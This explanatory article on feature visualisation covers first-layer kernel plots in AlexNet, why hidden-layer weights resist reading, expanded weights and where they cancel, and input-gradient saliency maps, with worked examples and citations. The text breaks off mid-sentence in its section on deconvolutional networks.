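# From plotting neural network weights to optimising inputs: how feature visualisation works and where it fails

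## What a unit computes, and why first-layer weights can be seen as pictures

Feature visualisation is a group of methods for finding out what the parts of a neural network respond to. A neural network is a program that uses a very large number of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Programmers choose how these calculations are arranged, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in them, without indicating what each number does. A network may therefore sort photographs of dogs by breed even though its makers cannot say which of its parts, if any, detect ears.

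The most direct way to look inside a neural network is to plot its weights as an image. In networks that process images, this works well for the first layer but poorly for later ones, so researchers turned to methods that keep the weights fixed and vary the input. Some compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the response of a chosen part of the network. Others build an image that makes that response as large as possible. Most of the early evidence came from image classifiers, and researchers have since adapted the methods to language models.

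### Units, kernels and channels

The smallest working part of a network is a neuron. It takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), multiplies each by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The short form is z = w·x + b. The neuron then passes z through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the input (3, 1) gives z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron outputs 4. The input (1, 3) gives z = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0.

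A neuron's output is a number called its activation. "Unit" is a broader term than "neuron" and means any part of a network whose response someone wants to study. It can be a single neuron, a group of neurons that share their weights, the final score for a class such as "dog", or a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every input. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from one small patch and many neurons share the same weights. These shared weights are called a kernel, or filter. The network slides the kernel over the input, and at each position a neuron computes the weighted sum of the patch beneath it. The neurons that share a kernel make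 up a channel. They all respond to the same kind of pattern, each in a different place (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*). A colour image also has channels, one each for red, green and blue, so a first-layer kernel needs weights for all three.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet, the network that brought these methods into wide use, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest, leaving the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each 11 pixels wide, 11 high and 3 colours deep, so each has 363 weights. Each kernel moves 4 pixels at a time and is applied at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, so the layer has 290,400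 neurons but only 34,848 weights. If each neuron had its own weights instead of sharing a kernel, the layer would need about 105 million, more than the 60 million parameters in the whole network.

### The gradient used in training and the gradient with respect to the input

A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable number. Each derivative is the rate at which some result changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Two gradients matter for feature visualisation, and they differ in which numbers are treated as adjustable.

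Training adjusts the network's weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues began with random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They showed the network 128 images at a time, computed how changing each weight would affect the quality of its answers, and moved every weight a small step in the direction that would improve them. About 90 passes through the photographs, or some 840,000 steps, took five to six days on two graphics cards.

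The input gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that back-propagation, which finds how the weights should change in training, also finds how the image should change in visualisation. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) draws the same parallel in its review of these methods.

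A first-layer neuron computes the sum w·x + b. The derivative of this sum with respect to the weight wᵢ is the pixel xᵢ, and its derivative with respect to the pixel xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. The input gradient of the sum is therefore the list of weights, whatever the image. A ReLU changes this only by setting the gradient to zero wherever the sum is negative. So a drawing of a first-layer kernel is also a drawing of an input gradient. Deeper in the network, the input gradient differs from one image to the next, so no single drawing can represent it.

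### Why a picture of the weights is a picture of the preferred input

Each weight in a first-layer kernel belongs to one pixel position and one colour, so one can draw the kernel as a small colour image, choosing only the brightness and contrast. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives this direct link to the colour channels as the reason first-layer weights are easy to understand as images. The link makes the drawing possible, but the drawing is informative because it also shows the input that excites the neuron most.

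To say which input activates a unit most, we have to restrict the size of the input. If pixel values could grow without limit, so could the activation, and no input would be best. The usual condition fixes the input's length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), at some number r. Image networks often subtract the average from the pixel values first, as AlexNet does, so zero means average brightness and negative numbers mean darker. The length of a patch then measures its total departure from the average.

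Among all inputs of length r, the one with the largest w·x is r·w/‖w‖. To prove it, split any input x into a piece that lies along w and a piece u at right angles to w:

x = a·w/‖w‖ + u, with w·u = 0

The piece u adds nothing to the weighted sum, so w·x = a‖w‖. By Pythagoras, a² + ‖u‖² = r². Hence a cannot exceed r, and it equals r only if u is zero. The largest possible value of w·x is r‖w‖, and r·w/‖w‖ is the only input that reaches it. ∎

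The bias adds the same amount for every input, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so neither changes which input of length r gives the largest output. The exception is a neuron whose bias is so negative that r‖w‖ + b is not above zero, since it outputs zero for every input of that length. Otherwise, this input is w multiplied by a positive number, so the two pictures are identical once their brightness is rescaled for display. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) state this result in passing in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, as the simple case of activation maximisation, a method they meant for deeper layers.

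This argument depends on the condition on length. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens without it. If pixel values only have to lie between 0 and 1, the best input has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 everywhere else. For the weights (3, 1, −2) that gives (1, 1, 0), in which the strong and weak positive weights look alike and the negative weight looks the same as a weight of zero. With length fixed at 1, the best input is about (0.80, 0.27, −0.53), which keeps the proportions of the weights. A penalty on length also keeps them. To maximise w·x − λ‖x‖², where λ sets how heavy the penalty is, we set the derivative w − 2λx to zero and get x = w/(2λ), which is the weights at a different scale.

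However, real patches differ in length. The weighted sum equals ‖w‖‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the kernel w and the patch x, so a strong patch that matches the kernel badly can produce a larger sum than a faint patch that matches it perfectly. For example, the cosine of 60 degrees is one half, so a patch at that angle produces a larger sum than a perfect match if it has more than twice the contrast. The picture of a kernel therefore shows the best pattern at a given strength, but not which photographs activate the neuron.

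### The 96 first-layer kernels of AlexNet

Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 of their first-layer kernels as small colour tiles, and the figure became the standard example. Many tiles show stripes or a single edge, at various angles and spacings. Others show blobs of colour. By the argument above, neurons whose tile has a light band beside a dark band at 45 degrees respond most to an edge at that angle, with light and dark on the same sides as in the tile.

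The tiles also show an unplanned effect of splitting the network across two graphics cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of each layer's kernels on each card and let the cards exchange activations only at certain layers. The 48 first-layer kernels on one card came out almost without colour, and the 48 on the other came out mostly coloured. This happened in every training run, regardless of the random starting weights, and it cannot be detected from the overall error rate.

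Fleuret's course handout *Looking at parameters* shows similar pictures for a small network trained on handwritten digits. The network's 32 first-layer kernels, each 5 by 5 pixels in shades of grey, look like edges in different orientations. Erhan and colleagues note that first layers trained on digits often contain detectors for pen strokes, while those trained on patches of natural photographs tend to contain Gabor filters, which are short runs of stripes that fade out towards the sides.

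AlexNet is an unusually favourable case, though. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues remark that its kernels are large enough to show a visible pattern. The deeper network that Yu and colleagues compared with AlexNet uses 3 by 3 pixel kernels throughout, which leave little room for stripes. Even in AlexNet, the 34,848 weights shown in the famous figure are only about 0.06% of the network's parameters.

### What researchers diagnose from kernel plots

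Since the weights start out random, a kernel looks like television static before training, and any order that appears later comes from training. Yu and colleagues describe the AlexNet figure as a way to judge whether the trained parameters differ from randomness. Practitioners also use the plots to judge how well training went. A well-trained network usually has smooth, clean kernels, while speckled ones can mean that training stopped too early, or that the weights were constrained too little and the network fitted the quirks of its training images. AlexNet's training constrained the weights by pulling each one slightly towards zero at every step, and Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the network needed this to do well even on its training images.

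In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used such pictures to change a network's design. While training a close relative of AlexNet, they saw that a few first-layer kernels dominated the rest, so they scaled down any kernel whose weights had a root-mean-square value above 0.1. In AlexNet's own first layer, they found very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. Pictures of the second layer, made by a different method, showed artefacts that they attributed to the 4-pixel step between neighbouring patches. They cut the kernels from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive kernels and fewer "dead" ones, and the network classified images more accurately.

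This is good evidence that kernel plots can help an engineer. It supports any particular interpretation of the plots less strongly, because Zeiler and Fergus changed kernel size and step together and based part of their diagnosis on the second layer.

### Large weights on inputs that carry no signal

Simonyan and colleagues introduce their method with a linear model, in which a class score is w·x + b, and remark that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel for the class. This is true if importance means effect on the score. But a large weight does not necessarily mean that evidence for the class appears at that pixel, even in a model this simple.

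Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made the point about brain recordings, where researchers often train a linear classifier on many sensors and then treat its weights as a map of where a mental process occurs. Suppose one sensor records a signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, so that x₁ = s + d. A second sensor records only the disturbance, so that x₂ = d. The best readout of the signal is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, but the second sensor carries none of the signal, and its weight serves to cancel the disturbance. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the sensors carries the signal. They ask the reader to imagine a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut.

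An input that tells us nothing about the class on its own can even get the larger weight. In their next example, the two classes differ in the average value of x₁ (1.5 against −1.5) but not in x₂. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. But the two inputs share noise, so the best linear classifier, which reaches 0.92, gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights of such a readout a filter, and distinguish it from the pattern, which is how the signal shows up across the inputs. For linear models, they recover the pattern, up to scale, by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. In the second example, the noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The weights (1, 2) then become 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 for x₁ and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for x₂,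 which is the correct pattern. The conversion needs data because the weights do not contain the covariances.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied this analysis from brain imaging to neural networks, stating that in a linear model with a signal and a disturbance, the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. In the heartbeat example, if the second sensor picked up the heartbeat at half strength, the best readout would be x₁ − 2x₂. The weight on the second sensor, which contains no signal, would double even though the signal had not changed. Independent noise in the sensors makes the effect milder. If both sensors pick up the heartbeat at full strength and each adds independent noise as strong as the heartbeat, the weight on x₂ shrinks to half the size of the weight on x₁.

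*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction between filters and patterns to erasing a concept from a trained model's activations. Removing the filter direction disables one detector but leaves information about the concept that another linear readout can recover, whereas removing the pattern direction removes everything about it that a linear readout could find. In the two-sensor example, removing the filter direction leaves the sum x₁ + x₂, which still contains s, while removing the pattern direction leaves x₂, which does not.

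Among inputs of a given length, the readout x₁ − x₂ still responds most when x₁ is positive and x₂ equally negative. But the input that excites a unit most may differ from what the unit detects in ordinary data. According to the same 2026 paper, filter and pattern coincide only when the inputs vary independently of one another and equally in all directions. Photographs are far from meeting this condition, because neighbouring pixels and the three colours of one pixel tend to brighten and darken together. If a kernel has positive weights for red and negative weights for green, a picture of it can't show whether it detects red without green or subtracts the brightness that both colours share.

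### Judging a network by its first layer

It is also a mistake to judge a whole network by how its first layer looks. Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of three-layer network, without labels, on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. The first-layer kernels of the stacked denoising autoencoders (networks that learn to restore corrupted inputs) were tidy Gabor filters. Those of the deep belief network, whose layers each learn to model the activity of the layer below, lacked that structure. The researchers write that they might have dismissed the deep belief network as a bad model of natural images if they had seen only these plots.

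They then used activation maximisation to find the inputs that most strongly activated units in higher layers. In the second layer of the unpromising network, these inputs were a mixture of Gabor-like patterns and gratings, and the researchers concluded that the network was "learning something quite interesting" after all. They judged this by eye and acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing such pictures. Still, this one case is enough to show that untidy first-layer kernels do not rule out structure in higher layers.

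Their explanation for the untidy kernels is also a reason to be cautious about tidy ones. Changing the learning rate, the size of the training steps, produced visibly different kernels. Some of their networks learned Gabor filters, but these were never the networks that reconstructed the photographs most accurately.

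## Why the weights of hidden layers cannot be read as pictures

After the first layer, a network's weights connect units to other units instead of to pixels. Researchers rarely look at these hidden weights. *Visualizing Weights* describes this as surprising, since neuroscientists would greatly value such complete access to a brain. The paper suggests three barriers: a weight between two units means little without knowing what the units respond to, many of the interactions that matter are indirect and run through several layers, and there are too many weights to inspect. A separate difficulty is that quite different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function.

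### Input channels that are not colours

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Picking one input channel and one output channel gives a small grid of numbers, which we can draw as a grey tile. A first-layer kernel has only three such tiles, which combine into one colour picture, but a second-layer kernel has a tile for every channel of the first layer. A bright square in the corner of one tile means that activity of that channel, in that corner of the patch, raises the unit's output. The tile doesn't show what the channel itself responds to, so we can't tell from the tile what this implies about photographs.

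Fleuret prints such tiles for two networks. The second layer of the small digit classifier has 64 kernels with 32 tiles each, and the handout shows half of these 2,048 tiles. The second layer of a version of AlexNet has 192 kernels with 64 tiles each, and the handout shows 300 of these 12,288 tiles. Fleuret finds it difficult to tell from the tiles what the units do, and recommends building an input that maximises a unit's response instead. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) reproduces a similar plot of 20 second-layer kernels, each 5 by 5 with 16 channels. According to the survey, the plot shows which pattern excites each unit most, but the pattern consists of first-layer outputs, and we do not know what those look like in pixels.

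Even the first half of that statement needs a correction in a ReLU network. The proof that a first-layer unit responds most to a scaled copy of its weights allowed negative inputs. A hidden unit's inputs are the activations h of the previous layer, and after a ReLU these cannot be negative. Write w⁺ for the weights with every negative one replaced by zero. Then, for any non-negative h of length r,

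w·h ≤ w⁺·h ≤ r‖w⁺‖

and if at least one weight is positive, the only h that reaches this maximum is r·w⁺/‖w⁺‖. For weights of 2 and −1, the best activations of length 1 are (1, 0), whereas a scaled copy of the weights would be about (0.89, −0.45). So the drawing of a hidden kernel differs from a drawing of the activations it prefers, and the dark squares show only what the unit prefers to be absent.

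A second complication is that some combinations of first-layer activations never occur. Neighbouring units receive input from overlapping patches of the image, and several channels may receive input from the same patch, so their activations depend on one another. The combination that would activate a hidden unit most strongly may be one that no image can produce.

### Thousands of weights for one unit

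Even if we knew what every channel responds to, the weights would still be hard to read as pictures. A 3 by 3 kernel over 256 input channels has 2,304 weights, more than six times as many as a first-layer kernel in AlexNet, and plotting them produces 256 tiles of nine squares each. A layer with 256 such kernels has 65,536 tiles. Some networks also use 1 by 1 kernels, whose tiles are single squares with no shape to recognise.

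The usual shortcut is to look only at the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* does this, but notes that it leaves out a long tail of small weights whose importance is unknown. These small weights could matter a great deal together. If a unit has one weight of 1 and 2,303 weights of 0.05, and its inputs vary independently and equally, each input's share of the variation in the weighted sum is proportional to the square of its weight. The squares of the small weights add up to about 5.76, so the large weight accounts for only 15% of the variation. Real weights are less extreme, but a picture of a unit's few strongest connections can still omit most of what determines its activation. Large weights can also be misleading. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, large weights in language models sometimes join components that never interact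 on real data.

Another shortcut is to compress a kernel's input channels into three groups and display them as red, green and blue. *Visualizing Weights* does this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few parts that add up. The pictures have clear spatial structure, so they are a quick check that a layer has learned something. They also make it easy to spot weight banding, in which the kernels of a network's final few layers turn into horizontal bands if the network averages each channel over all positions after its last convolutional layer.

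But the colours in these pictures stand for mixtures of channels, and someone still has to find out what each mixture responds to. The mixtures are also awkward to calculate with, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, not on the mixtures.

### Different weights, same function

The neuron from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, outputs 4 for the input (3, 1). If a unit in the next layer gives this neuron a weight of 0.5, the neuron contributes 2 to that unit's sum. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 makes them 20, −10 and −10, and raises the neuron's output to 40. If we also multiply the outgoing weight by 0.1, making it 0.05, the contribution is 2 again. The two changes cancel for every input, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c.

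*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) states the general rule that multiplying the incoming weights and bias of any hidden neuron by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, does not change the function the network computes. The same holds for a whole channel in a convolutional layer.

Rescaling does little harm to first-layer plots. Because the scale of the pixels is fixed, it makes a whole first-layer kernel stronger or fainter without changing its pattern. But in the second layer, the tile for each input channel can be rescaled separately. For example, a unit might have a weight of 3 on channel A and a weight of 1 on channel B. If we multiply A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weights by 0.1, the 3 becomes 0.3. Judging by the largest weight, we would now take B for the unit's main input, though the network behaves exactly as before.

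Training partly determines these scales. The pull towards zero used in training AlexNet and many other networks amounts to a penalty on the squares of the weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this penalty promotes a balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. If the incoming parameters have length p and the outgoing weights have length q, rescaling by c changes the penalty to c²p² + q²/c². This is smallest when the two rescaled lengths, cp and q/c, are equal.

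So comparing hidden weights in a network trained this way is less arbitrary than the algebra alone suggests, but it still leaves out how active each input is. A better measure of a connection would be its weight multiplied by the typical activation of the unit it comes from, since rescaling does not affect that product. However, we can't calculate this product from the weights alone, because we have to run the network on data to find the typical activation.

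Other designs allow other changes, several of which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect in a survey:

- In batch normalisation, a network standardises each unit's weighted sum across a batch of examples. One can then multiply the incoming weights by any positive number without compensating anywhere else, so the overall strength of the kernel carries no information.
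- In networks that use the function tanh instead of ReLU, one can reverse the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The kernel's plot then turns into its own negative, with light and dark exchanged.
- In the attention layers of transformers, the design behind most language models, two weight matrices called query and key affect the result only through their product. One can mix the columns of one matrix in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the other, so a single column need not mean anything by itself.

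In all of these networks, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 256 channels has 256! possible orders, a number with 507 digits. Red, green and blue have a fixed order in an image file, but the order of hidden channels depends on the random starting weights. A pattern that runs across neighbouring channels in a plot of a hidden layer is therefore usually meaningless. Comparing channel 17 of one network with channel 17 of another is equally pointless, even if both networks learned the same features. Researchers who average the weights of separately trained networks have to match up the channels first.

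Deng and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks, any sufficiently smooth transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged for every setting of the weights is a combination of rescaling and reordering. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (which have connections that skip layers).

Some settings of the weights can allow further changes that leave the network's output the same. For example, if a unit's bias is so negative that the unit never becomes active, we can give it any outgoing weights we like, and a plot of the next layer could show strong connections that do nothing. But *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* shows that a sizeable part of the space of possible weights does not allow these further changes.

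### Adding up the filters of the previous layer

An early remedy gave hidden weights a context by translating them back into pixels. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, trained a two-layer network on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 14 by 14 pixels. The 400 first-layer kernels came out as edges, which one can simply look at. To draw a second-layer unit, the researchers added up the first-layer pictures, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the unit:

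picture = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

Here wⱼ is the kernel of first-layer unit j, and vⱼ is the second-layer unit's weight on it. If a second-layer unit has large positive weights on a horizontal edge and on a vertical edge that touches its end, the sum looks like a corner. Lee and colleagues drew 200 units and saw long contours, corners and junctions among them.

This network was well suited to the method because the training rule kept most units inactive most of the time, and the second-layer weights also turned out sparse, with a few strongly positive or negative and most very small. The researchers also tested the units without relying on the pictures. They showed the network pairs of lines meeting at various angles, copying an experiment on V2, an area of the visual cortex, in macaque monkeys. The four units whose results they printed responded most when their strongest first-layer components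 lined up with the lines. About 17% of the second-layer units responded best to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the monkey neurons and 2% of the units in an ordinary network trained without the sparsity rule. So the corners in the pictures match what the units respond to, at least for simple line drawings and a network with two layers.

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) extended the method to a convolutional network and to third-layer units in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. They made the third-layer pictures by adding up the second-layer ones in the same way. When they trained the upper layers on photographs of faces, the second-layer pictures looked like parts of faces and the third-layer pictures looked like larger combinations of those parts. They got similar results for cars, elephants and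 chairs.

Erhan and colleagues raised three objections to summing filters. There is no obvious rule for how many filters to include. Using only the strongest few can give a misleading picture because it ignores the rest of the layer. The sum also skips the nonlinear step between the layers, which may be an important part of what the network does. In their own comparison they used 100 filters per unit, a number they called subjective. Judging by eye, they found that on a network trained on handwritten digits, the sums seemed to recover only parts of the features found by activation maximisation, which were also sharper.

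The objection about nonlinearity is the most serious, because including every filter would answer the other two. Erhan and colleagues worked out when skipping the nonlinear step is harmless. Their first-layer units used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If sⱼ is the output of unit j, the slope of the curve at that point is sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and the input gradient of the second-layer unit is

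v₁s₁(1 − s₁)w₁ + … + vₙsₙ(1 − sₙ)wₙ

The gradient is the same sum of filters, except that each filter is also multiplied by its unit's slope. If all the units are on the steep middle part of the curve, the slopes are similar, and the gradient points in roughly the same direction as the plain sum. If some units are close to 0 or 1, their slopes are almost zero, so their filters add almost nothing to the gradient.

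The sparse network of Lee and colleagues does not obviously meet this condition. Training pushed the average first-layer activation towards 0.02, so for any one patch most units were probably on the flat part of the curve. With ReLU units, the slope is either 1 or 0, so the gradient includes only the filters of active units, while the plain sum includes every unit's filter whether or not the unit is active.

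### Expanded weights

It is still useful to multiply the weights of several layers together as if the nonlinear steps between them were linear. *Visualizing Weights* calls the product expanded weights. If the rows of a matrix W are the first-layer filters and v lists a second-layer unit's weights on them, the expanded weights are vW. Lee and colleagues drew the same sum with some of the filters left out. The product can also start at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. In practice, *Visualizing Weights* replaces each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and uses software to compute the product as a gradient.

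Expanded weights do not depend on the arbitrary scale or order of the units in between. If we multiply wⱼ by 10 and vⱼ by 0.1, the product vⱼwⱼ does not change, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

They are especially useful for skipping bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few to save computation. InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, has many of these. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes two layers, mixed3a and mixed3b, in which some branches have a bottleneck of 1 by 1 kernels followed by 5 by 5 kernels. It treats the two steps as one and plots the product of their weights, although there is a ReLU between them. The units in a bottleneck often respond to several unrelated things, so going straight to the wider layer before it tends to give clearer results.

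Expanding the weights can also reveal a simpler rule than the individual connections suggest. Unit 208 in mixed3b responds to a patch whose centre is black and white. Its strongest inputs in mixed3a are several units that distinguish black and white from colour. When the researchers expanded the weights one layer further back, they saw that these connections together make the unit respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

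### A network whose expanded weights are zero

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how expanded weights fail:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

At most one of the two differences is positive, so the output is the distance between the inputs, whichever of them is larger. The hidden units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the output unit gives each of them a weight of 1. The expanded weights are therefore

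1·(1, −1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (0, 0)

Going by these weights, neither input has any effect on the output. In fact, the output depends on both inputs and on nothing else.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Actual output | Output according to the expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drawing the output unit's own weights, (1, 1), is no better. It suggests that the unit responds most when both hidden units are equally active, but no input can make both active, because whenever one is active the other is zero.

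We can say exactly what expanded weights measure in a network like this, with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If f(x) is the output for input x, then subtracting the output for −x and adding up over the hidden units gives

f(x) − f(−x) = vW·x

For image patches in which zero means average brightness, −x is the photographic negative of x. The expanded weights therefore give the difference between the unit's response to a patch and its response to the patch's negative. They omit any response common to both. The output |x₁ − x₂| is the same for x and −x, so the expanded weights capture none of it.

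A partial cancellation can be more misleading than a complete one, because a row of exact zeros might make a researcher suspicious, while small weights with a plausible pattern would not. Suppose the output unit had weights of 1 and 0.9. The expanded weights would be (0.1, −0.1), which look like those of a unit that responds weakly when x₁ is larger than x₂. The true output is 2 for the input (3, 1) and 1.8 for (1, 3), so the unit responds strongly to a difference in either direction, and only slightly more strongly when x₁ is larger.

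### Boundary detectors in InceptionV1

The same cancellation occurs in a real network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in the early layers of vision models that respond to fine detail (high frequency) on one side of a patch and smooth, coarse variation (low frequency) on the other, such as where a lawn meets a plain wall. Each unit has a direction, so fine detail typically excites it on one side and inhibits it on the other. In InceptionV1, these units feed boundary detectors in the next layer, such as unit 345 in mixed3b, which respond to a transition in either direction.

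Let x₁ be the amount of fine detail on the left of a patch and x₂ the amount on the right. A detector for detail on the left computes roughly ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its mirror image computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and a boundary detector adds the two outputs.

*Visualizing Weights* traces the connection to the boundary detector from unit 89 in the layer conv2d2, two layers earlier. This unit strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors in between, exciting some and inhibiting others at any given position. In the expanded weights from unit 89 to the boundary detector, these effects almost disappear. Fine detail can excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on what is on the other side of the patch, but someone who had only the expanded weights would conclude that it makes no difference. The basic version of compressing the weights into a few groups doesn't solve this problem, because it puts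 the detectors for both directions into the same group.

This example shows that the problem occurs in trained networks, but not how common it is, since the researchers did not count how many units cancel in this way. There is reason to expect more cases, because any unit that responds to a contrast regardless of its direction has to combine opposite detectors, and its expanded weights will show little or nothing of the contrast.

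The researchers mention several ways around this. Two are to search for the largest effect that one unit can have on another, or to collect the effects over many images and sort them into a few typical cases. The simplest is to compute the effect for one image. In the two-input network, only the first hidden unit is active at (3, 1), so the output near that point is exactly x₁ − x₂, and the weights that cancelled in the product are visible again.

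## Input gradients: what matters to a unit at one particular input

The expanded weights for the network that computes |x₁ − x₂| were (0, 0) because they include both hidden units, although no input activates both. The input gradient avoids this by also multiplying each hidden unit's contribution by the slope of its nonlinear function at the given input.

### The same weights, gated by the input

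The slopes enter because a change to a pixel has to pass through the first-layer units. If pixel xᵢ changes slightly, the weighted sum of first-layer unit j changes at the rate wⱼᵢ, its weight on that pixel. The output sⱼ of a sigmoid unit then changes at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)wⱼᵢ, and a second-layer unit h with weight vⱼ on it changes vⱼ times as fast. Erhan and colleagues add up these changes over all first-layer units, for all pixels at once:

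∂h/∂x = v′·diag(s(1 − s))·W

Here v′ is the weights v written as a row, the rows of W are the first-layer kernels, and diag(s(1 − s)) is a square table with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without this middle factor, the formula would be v′W, the expanded weights. Each slope scales its first-layer unit's contribution to the gradient. A unit with an output of 0.99 has a slope of about 0.01, so it counts about a twenty-fifth as much as a unit with an output of 0.5, whose slope is 0.25.

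With ReLU units, each gate is either fully open or fully closed. In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, the input (2, 1) activates only the hidden unit with weights (1, −1), so the gradient is (1, −1). At (1, 2), only the other hidden unit is active, and the gradient is (−1, 1). Both gradients are correct, because raising x₁ increases the output at (2, 1) and decreases it at (1, 2). Where x₁ equals x₂, the function has a kink and the gradient does not exist.

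A deeper network has one set of gates per layer, so the gradient is a longer product, such as v′·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁. Back-propagation computes this product from left to right, starting at the unit, and gets the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass.

The gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so rescaling or reordering the hidden units does not affect it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property implementation invariance.

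### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues turned the input gradient into a picture. Near a particular image I₀, a class score S behaves almost like a linear function,

S(I) ≈ w·I + b

where w is the input gradient at I₀. For each pixel they take the absolute values of the three derivatives, one per colour, and keep the largest. The result is a saliency map, which is bright where a small change to the pixel would alter the score most. They average the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

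Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they treated the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based program to complete the outline. An image counted as correct if any of five guesses was right, and by this measure their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on the positions of objects, while they had used only image labels. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, though the colour-based step also contributed to the result.

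Taking absolute values discards the sign of the derivative, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* why this often helps. A classifier should recognise a ball whether it is dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, but making the ball brighter would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. The ball's pixels are evidence for the class in both cases, even though their derivatives have opposite signs.

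A more direct way to measure evidence is to remove part of the image and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) replaced small patches with plausible alternatives sampled from a model of the surrounding pixels. The sign of each value in their maps shows whether that part of the image counts for or against a class. In one photograph of a tabby cat, the ear counted as evidence for "tabby cat" in the network GoogLeNet, and much of the face counted against it. But one image took half an hour with AlexNet and five hours with VGG, a deeper classifier, whereas a saliency map needs a single backward pass.

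### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus had another way to project an activation back to pixels, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. They run an image through the classifier, choose one activation in a layer and set all others in that layer to zero. Then they work backwards, repeating three steps at each layer:

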